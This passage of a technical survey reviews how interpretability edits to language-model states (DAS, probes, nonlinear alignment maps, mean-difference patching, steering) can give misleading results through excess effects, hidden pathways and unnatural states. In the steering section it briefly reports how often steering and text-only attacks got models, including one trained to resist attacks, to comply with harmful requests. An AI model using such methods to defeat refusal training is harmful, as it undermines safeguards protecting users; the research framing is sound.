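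The check weakens both published results. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the sentiment experiment, the direction scored 114.7%, with an uncertainty range from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the original 109.8% is not reliably above 100%. In CausalGym, DAS does score higher than whole-state patching, but this doesn't show that DAS locates concepts better. Part of the gap between DAS and simpler methods came from an error in the benchmark's code, which swapped the token positions of the base and source inputs and affected 19 of the 29 tasks. After a correction, simpler methods such as the difference between two class averages came close to whole-state patching on these tasks. DAS still scored higher than whole-state patching on all 19, at each of the five model sizes Tanyel and Ayvaz reran.

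The check compares only the sizes of effects, so the illusory direction in the three-unit network would pass it, because its effect exactly equals that of the whole state. Whole-state patching is also a poor reference when an experiment is meant to change one attribute and leave others alone. Some of RAVEL's pairs require this, and copying the whole state is bound to fail on them.

Defenders of causal abstraction can accept most of this. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) hold that an explanation should identify what makes a difference to an outcome and allow some control over it. A direction with an excess does make a difference, and Tanyel and Ayvaz agree that the output moves further. Causal abstraction requires the network's answers to match the algorithm's after corresponding edits to both. A direction can meet that requirement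 with or without an excess, and a larger effect does not count as better. The excess is a stronger objection to ranking sites or methods by effect size, and to claiming that the network itself produces all of a learned effect.

### A direction that predicts birth year but does not change it

A direction can also have too little effect. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) looked for the birth year of well-known people in Llama-2-7B. They gave the model 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", so that the next digit indicates the decade, and took the layer 8 state at the end of the name. Heinzerling and Inui had already found that edits along some directions change the years this model gives, so an edit that fails here suggests that the direction was badly chosen.

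Emneby and colleagues found three directions, then patched each one from one person to another. The first came from ordinary least squares, which fits a linear probe by minimizing squared error. The second came from ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. The third came from DAS, which trains the direction so that the predicted decade after a patch matches the source person's decade.

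| Method | Error in reading birth year | Error in decade after patching | Variance of states along the direction | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge regression | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

The least-squares probe reads birth years very well, with a reading error far below the 1 that always guessing the average year would give. But patching along its direction gives the same error as making no edit. Patching along the other two directions roughly halves that error, although they read birth year less accurately.

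The reason lies in how least squares assigns weights. Emneby and colleagues describe the states by their principal components, perpendicular directions along which the readings are uncorrelated. For n prompts, the probe's weight on a component is

weight = covariance with birth year ÷ (variance + λ/n)

and ordinary least squares is the case λ = 0. If a component hardly varies, the divisor is close to zero, and even a tiny accidental covariance produces a large weight.

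Suppose one component has a variance of 4 and a covariance with birth year of 0.8, and another has a variance and covariance of 0.0001 each. With 8,000 prompts, random sampling alone typically produces a covariance of about 0.0001 in the second component. Least squares gives the first component a weight of 0.8 ÷ 4 = 0.2 and the second a weight of 1, so the probe points mostly along the second component, which contributes noise. If two people differ by 4 on the first component and barely on the second, a patch along this direction changes the first component by only 0.15, or 4% of the real difference. With λ = 10,000, the penalty Emneby and colleagues chose for Llama, the weights become 0.15 and 0.00008, and a patch transfers nearly all of the difference.

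Testing the probe on new people would have given some warning. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the data, the error of least squares rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while that of ridge regression rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. But in a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process, the least-squares probe also did better on new sequences, with about a tenth of the error of ridge regression, yet edits along its directions had virtually no effect. A single direction with almost no variance held 91.5% of that probe's weight.

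The null result from patching the least-squares direction is evidence only against that direction. A researcher who had tried no other would have been wrong to conclude from it that Llama does not use a linear representation of birth year. Under Geiger and colleagues' definition of causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if at least one translation of its states, from an allowed class, makes the two match, so one failed direction doesn't rule out the others. DAS searches for a direction by measuring the effects of edits, whereas a probe searches for one from which the property can be read accurately.

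The evidence that ridge regression finds the right direction is weaker than the evidence against least squares. Emneby and colleagues tried about a dozen values of λ and kept the one whose edits worked best, so the ridge direction also depends partly on intervention results. They tested a single large language model, and their theory covers numerical targets, while most probes sort states into categories. The close match with DAS is encouraging because ridge regression isn't trained on the effects of edits. The match would be more convincing if we also knew the effect of patching the whole state at the same site, since a DAS direction can itself have effects that the network doesn't produce there.

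### Alignment maps that can fit almost any algorithm

After a failure, researchers can also search beyond straight directions, because the network may store a variable along a curve. But Sutter and colleagues show that a search with enough freedom will succeed whatever the network does.

An alignment map φ generalizes the orthogonal matrix of DAS. It can be any reversible function that gives each state new coordinates. To patch a variable, one applies φ to the base and source states, copies the chosen coordinates from the source into the base, and applies the inverse of φ to turn the result back into an ordinary state. DAS is the special case in which φ is a rotation or reflection.

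Sutter and colleagues prove that for any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, some φ gives an IIA of 100%. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer gives different inputs different states, that for each possible output every layer has a state that produces it, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables. Roughly, the theorem holds because each state identifies its input, so φ can look up each variable's value and write it into its own coordinates. A patch then creates a combination of coordinates that may not belong to any real input, and the inverse of φ can map that combination to whichever state makes the network give the algorithm's answer.

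The theorem proves only that such a map exists. Sutter and colleagues trained φ as a reversible neural network to test whether one can be learned. On the task of comparing two pairs of shapes, rotations had found the expected variables in the early layers of a small network but not in the third. The nonlinear maps found them in every layer, so their success no longer indicated where the network computed those variables. The nonlinear maps also reached an IIA of over 80% in a network with random weights.

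The experiments on indirect object identification used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one variable, the order in which the two names appear. Nonlinear maps reached 100% IIA in randomly initialized models of every size, even though these models cannot do the task. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the maps still aligned the algorithm with the trained versions to a considerable degree. In these cases the map must be supplying much of the computation that the experiment attributes to the network.

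The nonlinear maps failed to fit one algorithm, which copies the first shape into a variable, and IIA for it stayed near 50%. Sutter and colleagues thought the maps were too small, since the information seemed to be present in the states.

Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in another form, but a perfect score is uninformative if any map is allowed. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map can be, and note that the earlier debate over how powerful probes should be was never resolved.

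Geiger and colleagues accept that implementation is relative to a class of translations, and argue that the choice of class should depend on the explanation's purpose. They point out that in the shapes task, matching the algorithm's variables to groups of neurons failed, but a rotation was enough. They know of small recurrent networks that store sequences nonlinearly, with a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length. But as of August 2025, they knew of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly. So restricting translations to linear maps has apparently excluded little in such models so far, though studies that look only for linear variables would seldom find any other kind.

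Geiger and colleagues also argue that these questions are best settled by generalization and prediction, and one of Sutter and colleagues' experiments supports them. IIA was low when the test sentences contained names absent from training, because the map had learned about particular names rather than a general way to read their order. Linear maps also followed the model's ability more closely. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but linear maps came close to perfect alignment only once its training was complete. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear maps, but that they cannot justify the preference formally.

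Researchers might also use knowledge of the subject matter to choose a class of maps. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes taking constraints on alignment maps from linguistic theory, so that a test can prove them wrong. Joshi and colleagues look to causal inference for the conditions under which a mapping from activations to concepts is valid. In either approach, researchers would state their assumptions before the search, which makes it harder to enlarge the class of maps until one fits.

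### Testing explanations on random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing about a task, so a method that explains how it solves the task has produced a false explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) argues for testing methods on such networks as a routine control. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. Standard methods found brain activity related to the people's emotions, because the analysis made thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number.

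The control works as a statistical test. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and record a score, such as a probe's accuracy or the IIA. They then give the network new random weights B times, repeat the whole analysis each time, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, none of which matches the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty such networks are enough to bring p below the usual threshold of 0.05.

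Méloux and colleagues applied the test to linear probes on BERT. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random versions of BERT at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The other layers may still contain the information, because a word's identity reveals much about its part of speech, and that information survives a pass through random layers. Unlike a comparison with guessing, the control shows how much training has added.

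More specific controls include randomizing a single block, rotating the states at random, shuffling the labels, or using a checkpoint from early in training. In Pythia-160m, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained vectors for each token and randomized only the layers above them. Linear probes for the location of named places explained about 45% of the variance from the token vectors alone, and about 38% after the random layers. Probes on the trained model's last layers did significantly better than probes on the random ones, but most of what the probes could read was already in the token vectors.

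Researchers in causal abstraction have used this kind of control before. Sutter and colleagues note that the CausalGym paper and the developers of DAS had already reported above-chance scores on random networks. Combined with the restriction to linear maps, the control also answers part of the dilemma, because a linear map would not have produced a near-perfect score in an untrained model on the indirect-object task.

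Méloux and colleagues also give an example in which causal abstraction's usual edit does better than ablation. Two components, A and B, each copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either component is 1. Ablating one component by setting it to 0 leaves the output unchanged for both inputs, so ablation supports three explanations equally well: A alone, B alone, or both. Patching A with its value from input 1 while the network runs on input 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out B alone. The corresponding patch to B rules out A alone, leaving the correct explanation, which includes both components.

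In a large network, nobody knows in advance which patches will distinguish the candidate algorithms. Two incompatible algorithms can both reach a high IIA and score far higher than they do on random networks. The random-network control also applies to a method's overall score, so it can't show whether the trained network produces a particular effect at a particular site. A comparison with whole-state patching in the same network tests that more directly.

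## A small network that gives the expected answer by a path it never normally uses

Patching a single direction combines parts of two natural states into one that the model may never produce by itself. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (ICLR 2026), Satchel Grant, Simon Jerome Han, Alexa Tartaglini and Christopher Potts measured how far common edits move a model's states from natural ones. They also built a small network in which one such edit produces the expected answer through a unit that is inactive on every natural input.

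### Why a patched state can be unnatural

Suppose a layer's natural states have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. Let the base state be (0, r) and the source state be (r, 0). Patching the source's first coordinate into the base gives (r, r). This state is r√2, or about 1.41r, from the centre, so it lies outside the disc even though both of its coordinates come from natural states. If natural states cover the disc evenly, about one random pair in ten gives a patched state outside it.

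Grant and colleagues prove that some patch will produce a state outside a given set unless the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. One can build any such combination by copying in one coordinate at a time from states in the set that have the right values, so if no patch leaves the set, it must contain every combination. If the set is also convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes, which for DAS are the learned axes. Natural states don't fill a box if, for example, high values on one axis never occur together with low values on another.

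### Measured departures in three methods

Grant and colleagues then compared edited states with natural ones in language models. For mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between two groups' average states, they repeated an experiment by Feng and Steinhardt on how models link entities to their attributes, using 100 contexts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For DAS, they took 1,000 states from an earlier experiment that the method's developers ran on another Llama-based model.

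They also tested sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each state from a few learned features. The rebuilt state is only approximate, so inserting it into a run is an edit even if the researcher changes no feature. The comparison used 2,000 rebuilt states from layer 25 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. Grant and colleagues subtracted the distance between two sets of natural states, since that is not zero either. By this measure, all three methods moved states away from the natural ones. The result shows that departures are common, but not how much they matter, because the distance includes changes along directions that later layers ignore. It also depends on the scale of a layer's activations, so it can't rank the three methods.

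Some evidence suggests that reconstruction errors affect the output. According to *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), Gurnee found that replacing an early state with its reconstruction changed a model's predictions more than replacing it with a random vector at the same distance from the original. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because Gurnee drew the random directions evenly from the whole space. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim found that GPT-2 responds much less to such directions than to random directions that share the average and covariance of real states.

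### A unit that no natural input activates

The network that Grant and colleagues built takes a state with four coordinates, x₁ to x₄, and feeds it to three hidden units. Each is a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, x₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The score is the sum of the three units. A positive score means class A, and a score of 0 means class B. Each class has two natural states. The average class A state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average class B state is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so mean-difference patching adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) to each class B state.

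| State | Coordinates | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A₂ | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B₁ | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B₂ after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of A₁ and A₂ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

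The edit turns both class B states into class A, but in different ways. The edited B₁ has a positive score only because of unit 3, which is 0 for all four natural states. Unit 3 is a hidden pathway, so this flip doesn't show how the network normally recognises class A.

The edited B₂ has a positive score because of unit 1, which the network also uses to recognise A₁. Its hidden activations, (0.25, 0, 0), are the same as A₁'s, so everything after this layer runs as it would on a natural input. But the edited B₂ activates unit 1 only because of its fourth coordinate, which is left over from B₂ and is always 0 in natural class A states. That coordinate contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and without it unit 1 would be 0.

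Grant and colleagues propose checking whether the flip survives when the edited state is moved to the nearest point in the region between natural class A states. Here that region is the line from A₁ to A₂, and the nearest point for both edited states is the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0. They conclude that the departure from natural states caused the flip.

However, the check cancels both flips, including the one that uses unit 1. It does so because it produces the average of two states that the network assigns to class A, and the network does not assign that average to class A. Every point on the line except the exact midpoint has a positive score, for example 0.05 for a mixture of 60% A₁ and 40% A₂. The check alone therefore can't distinguish an artifact from a real mechanism. Holding unit 3 at 0 does separate the two cases, because the score of the edited B₁ falls from 0.5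 to 0, while that of the edited B₂ stays at 0.25.

### When a departure is harmless

Some departures don't affect what the next layer computes because they lie in the null-space of its weights, as do parts of the MLP directions that Makelov and colleagues tested. The behavioural null-space extends this idea to a longer computation. It contains every change that leaves the final output the same for all the states under consideration, including changes that a nonlinear step removes, such as making a ReLU's negative input more negative.

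A departure can also be harmless along a direction that the network uses. Suppose later layers respond only to the sign of b, the second coordinate, and natural states are near (5, 3) or (1, 1). Patching b from a state near (1, 1) into one near (5, 3) gives a state near (5, 1), which never occurs naturally. But b is still positive, so the network behaves as before.

Whether a departure is harmless depends on what the researcher wants to claim. The conference slides for *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* distinguish claiming to have found *a* pathway that does something from claiming to have found *the* pathway that does it. Unit 3 supports the first claim about class A but contradicts the second. A change that later weights cancel is harmless to a claim about the final output, but not to a claim about the steps in between. Grant and colleagues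 therefore think no list of harmless departures can hold for every claim.

An edit can also mislead without activating any silent unit. Suppose a layer's output is h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and h₁ always equals h₂ on natural inputs, so only h₃ and h₄ affect the result. The base state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 and the source state (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Patching only h₂ from the source into the base gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and an output of −1, which matches the source although h₃ and h₄ have not changed. Wu and colleagues described this situation as a network computing x − x + x. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practice.

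### Changes that appear only in other contexts

An edit may seem harmless in the contexts a researcher tests and still change the output in others. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. To illustrate it, they add a third class, C, and a number c that stands for the context. The network now chooses the class with the highest score, and A wins ties:

score for A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

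score for B = 0.25

score for C = unit 3 + c − 1

For the edited B₁, where unit 3 is 0.5, the scores for A and B are both 0.25 and the score for C is c − 0.5. The network answers A until c exceeds 0.75, and then C. In natural states, unit 3 is 0, so the score for C is only c − 1 and must exceed at least 0.25. The natural A₁, B₁ and B₂ switch to C when c exceeds 1.25, and A₂ when it exceeds 1.5. Between 0.75 and 1.25, only the edited B₁ gives C. (Grant and colleagues put the upper limit at 1, but the natural score for C is still 0 there.) A researcher who tested the edit only at c = 0 would see the expected answer and miss the change. The edited B₂ switches at 1.25, as A₁ does.

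Nobody can test every possible context to rule out dormant changes, so Grant and colleagues ask researchers to report how far their edits move states outside the null-space and to test the edits in several contexts. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of failures in merged models, did both. Its patch changed the model's first-token distribution by a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.003, compared with 0.236 for the main effect. The paper acknowledges that unchanged behaviour can't exclude a dormant change, and for its strongest edits it interprets only the order of the effects, not their size.

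*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) offers a similar defence of its edits to Gemma 3. The edited states had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, where 1 means that two states point the same way. However, 95% of pairs of natural states had a similarity of at least 0.997, so a value just above 0.99 would be unusual. Edits at a neighbouring control position moved states about as far but affected the model's stated confidence very differently, which is good evidence that the effect was not general disruption. The control result doesn't exclude a hidden pathway, because whether an edit activates one depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. For example, the edited B₁ and B₂ lie equally far from the natural class A states, yet only one activates unit 3.

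### How networks suppress small disturbances

A small departure may matter little if later layers remove it. Heimersheim took states from an early layer of GPT-2 Small and rotated them in random directions without changing their length. The model's output barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. This stable area around a real state is called an activation plateau. When he started from artificial states, drawn at random with the same average and covariance as real ones, the output began to change at once. Real and artificial states no longer differed in this way when he disturbed the last layer instead, so the layers in between seem to suppress small changes to real states.

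One commenter on the report argued that any model that performs well should have plateaus, because similar inputs produce slightly different states and usually need the same output. Heimersheim agreed that this sounds reasonable but said it doesn't explain how the model does it. Plateaus appear to require training. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found no plateaus in randomly initialized models, and found that the boundaries between plateaus became sharper as training progressed or models grew. At a boundary, a small change in the state can alter the output a great deal. *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge* (2025) describes the same pattern when moving from one real state to another, with little change for most of the distance and then a sudden shift.

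Evidence from newer models suggests that layers also move unnatural states back towards natural ones. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) found that layers usually make natural states somewhat longer, but often shorten artificial states with the same average and covariance. At the best layers, this difference alone separated the two kinds of state almost perfectly (AUROC 0.965 to 0.997 in three models). As the artificial states passed through more layers, their growth approached that of natural states. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, although similar growth is only indirect evidence that a state has become natural. The result also shows that a model can treat edited states differently from natural ones even when their average and spread match.

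Plateaus offer less protection for the edits that interest researchers. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) disturbed states in six models along directions for concepts such as gender or wealth, which they obtained by subtracting average states. The models were more sensitive to these directions than to mixtures of two of them. The paper summarises this with an exponent p, which is 2 if only the overall size of a disturbance matters and higher if the model is especially sensitive to single directions. It was about 2.3 for the concept directions and about 2 for random ones. The difference is modest, since with p = 2.3 an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to move the state only about 5% further to have the same effect as either direction alone.

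If an edit changed the model's answer, later layers did not suppress that edit. Plateaus are therefore a reason to worry less about small incidental departures, such as reconstruction errors, but not about the part of the edit that changes the answer.

### Training edits to stay near natural states

Ordinary DAS training rewards only the right answer after a patch, so it can choose directions that lead to unnatural states. Grant and colleagues add a counterfactual latent loss, which also rewards closeness to a natural example of what the edited state should be. Grant had introduced it in *Model Alignment Search* (2025), a method for comparing networks, for cases in which researchers can't intervene on one of the networks. For each edited state h′, they find natural states in which the algorithm's variables have the values that the patch is meant to produce, and take their average, h_CL. The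 loss is

½|h′ − h_CL|² − ½cos(h′, h_CL)

where cos is the cosine similarity. In the earlier example with singular and plural subjects, patching gave the state (0.2, −1.4), while natural plural states were near (1, −2). The squared distance between the two is 1 and the cosine is about 0.95, so the loss is roughly 0.50 − 0.47 = 0.03. A perfect match would give −0.5. Training adds a multiple ε of this loss to the usual DAS loss.

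To apply the method to the earlier DAS experiment on the Llama-based model, Grant and colleagues had to generate new data, because few inputs in the original dataset had exactly the required combinations of values. Small values of ε reduced the departure from natural states without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

They also tested a version that applies the loss only along the directions DAS has identified as causal, and trained it without rewarding the right answer. In the test, a small network sorted artificial states into ten classes. Each state had two meaningful coordinates and 16 coordinates of noise. The earth mover's distance along the meaningful coordinates was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS. Accuracy was almost the same, at 99.9% compared with 99.7% for ordinary DAS.

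The benefit was clearer when they trained the directions on one group of classes and tested them on another with different spacing. In that test, the new loss gave higher accuracy than the usual one. Across 30 training runs, the distance from natural states during training explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on the new classes, and accuracy was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in distance. This correlation doesn't show that the distance itself lowered accuracy, because the runs used three different losses and something else about the losses could have affected both.

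Averaging can also produce a poor target. If "class A" is the only variable in the ReLU network, h_CL is the average of A₁ and A₂, and the network doesn't assign that average to class A. Training towards it would remove both the hidden pathway and the right answer, unless the algorithm also distinguished A₁ from A₂. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden pathway may remain even when the departure is made smaller. They have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones, and they tested the modified loss only in simple artificial settings.

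### Planting hidden pathways in language models

Nobody knows in advance which successful edits to a real model use hidden pathways, so it is hard to test a method for detecting such edits. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen therefore added hidden pathways themselves, by inserting units into four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They set each unit's threshold just above the highest input it received on any benchmark prompt, so the unit stayed inactive unless an edit pushed a later state past the threshold. If an edit succeeded with the units on and failed with them off, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

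The tasks were to choose the right verb form and the right pronoun ("he" or "she"). Some pathways pushed individual neurons outside their natural range. Others spread their influence over 128 neurons and kept each one within its natural range, so that only the combination was unnatural. Liu and Chen tested how well different scores could identify which successful edits worked through the wrong mechanism. The table gives the range of average AUROC across models and tasks, where 0.5 is chance.

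| Score | Neurons outside their range | Neurons within their range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Grant and colleagues' test | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projecting, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural states often did worse than chance at identifying edits that used the planted pathways, because those edits tended to stay closer to natural states than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit was enough to activate a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often took a larger edit. This weakens the case for reporting distance as a safeguard and for using a loss that only reduces distance.

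Grant and colleagues' test isolates the part of an edited state that nearby natural states can't account for, adds that part to other natural states, and checks whether the output changes. Clamping repeats the edited run but keeps every later MLP neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer. If the model's preference for the answer then shrinks, the edit relied on unnatural activity. In the ReLU network, clamping holds unit 3 at 0. The high scores for neurons outside their range are partly a result of the test's design, because clamping almost switches the planted units off. Clamping was unreliable for neurons within their range, where the scores are more informative. Projecting the later activations onto nearby natural ones before clamping helped in most cases, but the combination still did no better than chance on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

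DAS readily found the planted pathways. When it was trained on models whose planted pathways pushed neurons outside their range, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task got most of their effect from those pathways. On verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share on the pronoun task from almost 100% to under 5%, while DAS still succeeded in 87% to 89% of cases. Unlike the counterfactual latent loss, this penalty applies to the layers after the edit, where the hidden pathway acts.

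These experiments show that DAS will use a hidden pathway if an easy one exists, but not that such pathways are common in ordinary models. To look for them, Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to the same four models without planted units. The test flagged at most 0.8% of successful edits on any task, whether the edits were made by patching whole states, mean-difference patching or DAS. They found more candidates when they barred DAS from using the direction it would normally choose and the direction along which the states vary most. In Qwen2.5-7B, the test then flagged 49 of 154 successful edits on verb agreement. Some of these may be false alarms, because clamping can also trigger compensation in later layers.

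The low rate for standard edits is evidence that they rarely use pathways that push individual neurons outside their range, since the test caught 80% to 94% of planted cases like these. But it caught at most 2.6% of planted cases in which every neuron stayed within its range, and it examined only MLP neurons at the last token. The test could therefore miss hidden pathways that work through unusual combinations of neurons or through attention, even if they were common.

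## Whether a steered state is one the model could reach by itself

Steering adds a vector whose length the researcher chooses, so the method doesn't keep the resulting state close to those that real inputs produce. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no prompt would make the unedited model produce a steered state.

### Why no prompt matches exactly

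A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a fixed list, so the set of possible prompts is countable, meaning one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each prompt gives one state at each layer and token position, so the states that a fixed model can reach are also countable, but the space they lie in is continuous.

A short argument comes close to proving that steering with a random vector v produces a state the model could not reach by itself. Adding λv to a natural state a gives another natural state b only if λv = b − a. There are only countably many such differences, so a vector drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of equalling any of them.

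Real steering vectors are not random. Researchers usually compute them from the model itself, by subtracting its average state on one set of prompts from its average state on another. Such a vector might happen to equal the difference between two natural states. To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues define, for any two prompts,

g(Θ) = |steered state on the first prompt − natural state on the second|²

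where Θ stands for all the model's weights. If the network uses smooth functions such as GELU, g is analytic, which means that near every point it equals a power series. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero, just as a polynomial in one variable has finitely many roots unless it is zero everywhere. It is therefore enough to find a single choice of weights for which g is not zero.

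The proof constructs such weights for every pair of prompts. In the simplest case, the two states are at different positions, i and k, and the constructed layers do nothing, so each state is a vector that marks its position. The two states can then match only if every prompt in one contrast set has length k and every prompt in the other has length i. Each pair of prompts therefore has probability zero of a match, and because there are only countably many pairs, the probability that any of them matches is also zero. Even if the steering vector is chosen to produce a match, the two runs almost surely differ again at the next token.

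The theorem assumes that the initial weights come from a continuous distribution and that training takes finitely many gradient steps. It also assumes that the contrast prompts vary in length and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Chat models violate this last assumption as stated, because their prompts all begin with the same special tokens. This gap seems fixable, since tokens common to both sets cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. More fundamentally, the theorem concerns exact real numbers. Computers store states with limited precision, so only finitely many states are possible and a match no longer has probability exactly zero. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to a few bits, but they found the same pattern in a 4-bit version of Llama.

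### Searching for a matching prompt

They also looked for matching prompts in three small chat models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families, each with about a billion parameters or fewer. They used one vector that affects refusal and one that gives the model an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. Their search algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token, keeps the one whose state matches, and moves on to the next position. On natural states, it recovered the original prompt. On steered states, it found no match even for the first token in any model. When they made it keep the nearest token at each position, it mostly rebuilt the original prompt, and the rebuilt prompt produced the unsteered answer.

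This search covers only prompts that match the steered run position by position. Mishra and colleagues also tried longer prompts, automatic prompt optimization, and learned vectors in place of tokens, but none reproduced the steered states.

Two of the attempts reproduced the behaviour. When 32 or 64 examples of steered answers came before the question, the unedited Llama model answered in the steered way more often, but its states were further from the steered ones than with no examples. When the prompt contained a steered answer and told the model to copy it, it did so word for word, but its states again differed from the steered ones.

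A prompt may produce the same behaviour as steering even if no prompt produces the same internal state, because a model that always chooses the highest-scoring token gives the same answer for a whole region of states. Mishra and colleagues' claim that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt" is therefore true only if behaviour includes the exact internal states. They are right to warn, though, that safety tests that steer a model do not show what its users could get it to do. In tests of compliance with harmful requests, a text-only method did about as well as steering in five of seven models, but it never worked on a model trained to resist such attacks, where steering worked 91% of the time.

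Exact reachability is also a very strict standard. In the earlier example with singular and plural subjects, changing the natural singular state (2, 1) by a random amount of about a millionth would almost surely produce a state that no prompt produces, although later layers would hardly respond. Heimersheim rotated GPT-2's states much further with almost no effect on the output. Failing this standard is therefore not evidence that an edit works through a hidden pathway. It would be more informative to know how close steered states come to natural ones, which Mishra and colleagues leave for future work, and whether later layers respond to both in the same way.

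### What happens as steering gets stronger

Strong steering makes a model incoherent, which is one sign that later layers respond differently. Mishra and colleagues had to halve the recommended strength of the persona vector in two of their three models because the output was garbage.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate this loss from the intended effect. For each prompt they take two matched answers, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review, to which the model gives probabilities P₊ and P₋. They then calculate

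preference = log(P₊ ÷ P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) ÷ (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Suppose the unsteered model gives each of two reviews a probability of 20%, so preference is 0 and utility is −0.4. If steering changes the probabilities to 9% and 1%, preference rises to 2.2, but utility falls to −2.2 because the probability that the model writes something else rises from 60% to 90%.

In Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, preference at first rose in proportion to steering strength, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. The utility measure is imperfect, since a model that wrote a different but equally good review would also score lower.

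Xu and colleagues hypothesize that utility falls because steering pushes states away from the region where training concentrated them, so that later layers no longer process them reliably. Curves derived from this hypothesis fit the measurements closely, but a decline with another cause could have the same shape. Changing the model's weights instead of its states produced the same trade-off, so it is not specific to steering.

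### Following the curve of natural states

If distance from natural states causes the damage, steering along a path that stays close to them should do less damage. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) tested this with lists of random whole numbers. After about a hundred numbers from a normal distribution, Llama-3.2-1B's predictions for the next number roughly follow that distribution. For distributions with a standard deviation of 100 and means from 300 to 700, the model's states lie along a curve. Steering in a straight line from the states for a mean of 300 towards those for 700 made the predicted distribution much wider by the time its mean reached 500. Steering along the curve largely preserved the width.

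The unedited model also predicted a wide distribution for about 300 tokens after the list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700. A steered state that lies off the curve for one kind of input may therefore still be among the states that real inputs produce.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, developed the idea into a general method. A manifold is a curve, a surface or their equivalent in more dimensions. Their main example uses questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", with every starting day and every number from one to seven. This gives 49 questions, seven for each answer. They fit the curve in three steps:

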